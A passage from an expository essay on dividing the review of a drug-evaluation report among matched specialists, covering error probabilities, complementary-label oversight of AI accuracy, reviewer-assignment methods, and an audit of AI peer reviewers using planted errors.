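| A health economist also takes over the cost model | 17% |
| An official who knows the funding rules also takes over the recommendation | 10% |

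A reader who assumes that the physician is equally good at checking every claim would expect a 10 percent chance that an error remains in the report, when the true chance is 28 percent. A better physician would hardly help, because even one who caught every error in the two medical claims would leave a 25 percent chance of an error in the other claims.

The 80 percent rate is optimistic. If five matched specialists each caught only 30 percent of errors, about the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers found planted ones, the chance of an error would be 31 percent, slightly worse than with the lone physician. Matching helps only if the reviewers are good at finding errors. The best evidence that they can be is that manuscripts improved when a medical journal added statistical reviewers.

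Errors in a real report are often linked, because misreading the main trial can also make the pooled estimate and the cost model wrong. If the five claims were always all right or all wrong, the chance of an error before review would be 10 percent instead of 41 percent, and a reviewer who caught one error would expose the rest. Reviewers' misses can also be linked. If five specialists each missed a fifth of errors independently, they would all miss the same error only about three times in 10,000, but if they all trust the same flawed trial, they will all miss its flaw.

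Errors can also come from how claims are combined. The pooled estimate of a 21 percent reduction might count every hospital admission, while the cost model applies it to the number of patients admitted at least once. The statistician and the economist could each approve their part without noticing the mismatch. If the report has an independent 10 percent chance of containing such a mismatch and nobody checks for it, the chance of an error rises from 10 to 19 percent, even with a good reviewer for every claim.

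### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no available specialist can answer a question, but each can say whether the answer lies in their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy. Suppose the AI diagnoses patients by choosing among four diseases, each from a different specialty. A cardiologist who doesn't know what a patient has may still be sure that it isn't the heart disease. This judgment is a complementary label, which identifies a wrong option but not the right one.

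1. For each patient, the organizers pick one of the four specialists at random.
2. They ask whether the patient has the disease from that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the organizers have the right answer. If the specialist says no, they record that disease as ruled out.
4. Among the patients with a ruled-out disease, they count how often the AI chose it.

Let *K* be the number of options, and *q* the share of the AI's answers that match the ruled-out option. If the AI's accuracy is *A*, it is wrong on a share 1 − *A* of the questions. Because the organizers pick specialists at random, each of the *K* − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A wrong answer therefore matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), and a right answer never does:

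*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

Rearranging gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

If each question has four options and 6 percent of the AI's answers match, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06, or 82 percent. The organizers can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of those questions.

This method requires more labels. Matches are rare, and multiplying their share by three also triples its random error. To get the same precision as from ordinary labels, which give the right answer, the organizers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary ones. Here the ratio is 1 + 2/0.82, or about 3.4, so 3,400 complementary labels replace 1,000 ordinary ones. The ratio rises quickly with more options and a weaker AI. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, the AI sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about 22 percent of the time, which makes the ratio more than 60.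 The protocol also yields an ordinary label whenever a specialist says yes, and combining both kinds gave steadier estimates.

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating labels from known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula is sensitive to them. If 2 percent of the ruled-out options were actually right, an AI with 82 percent accuracy would appear to have about 77 percent.

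The method also estimates average accuracy, which is little help in judging any one answer. In the four-disease example, 18 percent of the AI's answers are wrong. When a random specialist says "no" and this doesn't contradict the AI's answer, the answer is still wrong about 13 percent of the time, a small improvement for someone who has to sign off on one diagnosis.

Asking reviewers to rule out parts of an analysis may be more useful for locating a fault. Yin and colleagues suggest asking the engineers responsible for different parts of a product whether a bug comes from their part. A health service could do the same when an AI's cost model disagrees with an older one. A programmer might rule out the code and a physician might rule out the assumption about lasting benefit, which would leave an economist with fewer places to look.

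### How conferences assign reviewers

Matching papers to reviewers by hand is impractical at a large computer science conference. The 2022 AAAI conference on AI, for example, had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers in the data that Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*. Conferences typically use up to three signals: how closely a paper's text resembles the reviewer's own publications, whether both list the same subject areas, and the reviewer's "bid", which says how much they want to review the paper. Software combines these into one score for each pair. A simple version is

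score = *w* × text similarity + (1 − *w*) × bid

The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total score, while limiting each reviewer's workload and avoiding conflicts of interest.

Reviewers' bids on papers are scarce. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 278 papers received at most two positive bids. Some reviewers have conspired to be assigned each other's papers and praise them. Some conferences now add randomness to the assignments to make this harder, so that no reviewer can be sure of getting a particular paper.

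That randomness let Saveski and colleagues estimate how other scoring rules would have performed, by giving more weight to reviews from reviewer-paper pairs that another rule would have chosen more often. They measured review quality by how expert and confident the reviewers said they were. By that measure, relying more on text similarity led to better reviews, and the randomness itself did little harm. They didn't test whether those reviewers found more errors.

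Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, tested text matching more directly. They asked 58 researchers to rate how qualified they were to review papers they had read in the past year, then had several algorithms predict which of two papers a researcher had rated higher. The algorithms were wrong 12 to 30 percent of the time when the two ratings were far apart, and 36 to 43 percent of the time, not much better than chance, when both papers were within the researcher's expertise. The study encouraged researchers to include papers that might confuse software, so the algorithms may do better in ordinary use. Still, text matching is probably better at telling a health economist from a programmer than at telling which of two health economists knows more about lung disease.

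*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a single similarity score treats every overlap as equally important. Suppose a paper introduces a new training algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark. An expert on the benchmark and an expert on such algorithms might both score well, but the algorithm expert is better placed to judge the main contribution.

To train MERIT, Yang and colleagues had an AI model list three to six kinds of expertise that each paper requires and weight them by importance. The system learned to look for evidence of each kind in a reviewer's publications. It is meant to rate a reviewer as suitable only if they meet at least one core requirement and one other.

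MERIT agreed with reviewers' ratings of their own suitability 71.6 percent of the time. The same small model without this training agreed 67.1 percent of the time, and calling everyone unsuitable would have agreed about 58 percent of the time. A faster version trained on MERIT's judgments ranked pairs correctly 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for the best earlier method. These gains are small, and all the tests used computer science papers.

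The list of requirements may be more useful than the gain in accuracy. For the drug report, the list could include experience with lung-disease cost models and with pooling trials. However, MERIT can approve someone who lacks several of the listed skills, and an assignment that maximizes total similarity can give a paper three reviewers who all know the same part. The health service should instead check whether the reviewers together cover every claim.

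All three studies use reviewers' ratings of their own expertise as the standard. Stelmakh and colleagues have good reason to do this, because someone who has just read a paper knows better than an outsider whether they followed it. But if Ballantyne is right, self-ratings are least reliable for people who have gone outside their field without noticing.

### Measuring what each reviewer catches

Planted errors can provide the track record that Goldman wanted without waiting for one to accumulate. Even a manager with no training in economics can count how many errors each candidate caught. The manager should keep a separate count for each kind of claim, because an average would hide a physician's weakness on cost models.

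*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a design worth copying. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine-learning papers. There were four kinds of error: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each kind came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Twelve AI systems reviewed four copies of every astrophysics paper, three with errors and one without, and eleven of them did the same for the machine-learning papers. The table gives the detection rates of four systems on the astrophysics papers.

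| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General problems | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9% | 53% | 50% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The Stanford system catches 41 percent of errors overall but a much smaller share of citation errors, so someone who knew only the overall rate would trust it far too much on citations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Code have the same overall rate, but Claude Code was better at finding inconsistent numbers and GPT-5.5 was better at finding general problems.

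The figures are rough. The Stanford system caught 4 of 45 errors (9 percent) and reads only the first 15 pages of a paper. AI models judged whether each review had caught an error, and a person checked those judgments for only one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, which did best in the table. Stronger models have since come out, but the method would work equally well for them or for human reviewers.

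How well a reviewer catches a given type of error can depend on the field. GPT-5.5 caught 18 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics but 58 percent in machine learning, where it seems to have better knowledge of the literature. A health service that has economists review disease models should therefore test them on models of the same diseases.

A reviewer's procedure also affects which errors it catches. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, but never did. Skepthical is designed so that it must read them, and it caught 20 percentage points more of the citation errors. Before replacing a reviewer who scores badly on some kind of claim, a manager should find out whether the reviewer did the relevant check at all.

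False alarms should be broken down in the same way. On the error-free astrophysics papers, 30 percent of the leading systems' reports of mathematical problems were clearly false, compared with 3 percent of their reports of general problems.

Testing people this way is difficult mainly because it takes so many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 might have a true detection rate from about 49 to 94 percent. For one who catches 32 of 40, the range is still 65 to 90 percent. Forty errors for each of five kinds of claim would be 200 per reviewer, too many for most organizations. They could pool results by profession, or share them with other organizations that review similar reports. Writing realistic errors also takes expertise, although Zubeldia and colleagues had AI models do it.

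Matching helps most when reviewers have very different strengths and weaknesses. The AI systems in the table are good and bad at many of the same things, so sending each kind of error to whichever system caught most of it would raise detection only from Skepthical's 71 percent to about 74 percent. Human specialists probably differ more, since a statistician and a lung physician, for example, have had entirely different training.

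### Who checks how the parts fit together

Dividing the report among specialists leaves none of them responsible for fitting their judgments together. Ballantyne suggests that people should perhaps never work outside their field alone, and should test their answers on colleagues from the other fields involved. He compares such a group to people around a table with the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, who may argue over whose view is best unless someone guides them.

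In the drug report, the risk is greatest where a number passes from one claim to another:

- The cost model uses the pooled reduction in admissions. Do both define an admission in the same way, and do they cover similar patients?
- The model turns the improvement in breathlessness into a gain in QALYs. Does the gain last as long in the model as it did in the trial?
- The recommendation relies on the cost per QALY. Does it cover only the patients for whom the model calculated that cost?

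An assistant can check whether the two definitions differ, but deciding whether a difference matters usually takes both specialists. The statistician and the economist should therefore both approve the number that passes between them. They also need the records behind that number, because the final report may not show how either of them defined an admission.

Someone still has to make sure these conversations happen, and a person with what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise is well suited to the job. An official who has spent years on lung-drug committees may be unable to build a cost model or pool trials, but can follow both specialists and notice when they use the same word differently. The audit of AI reviewers gives only a rough indication of how many such mismatches a reviewer would catch, because its category of general problems includes both contradictions between sections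 and minor errors such as typos.

The official should vouch for less than the physician did when one person signed everything. The official should confirm only that every claim, and every number passed from one claim to another, has a named reviewer, and that someone has accepted each condition attached to a sign-off. For example, if the economist's sign-off depends on the benefit lasting for life and no physician has accepted that condition, the official should not sign.
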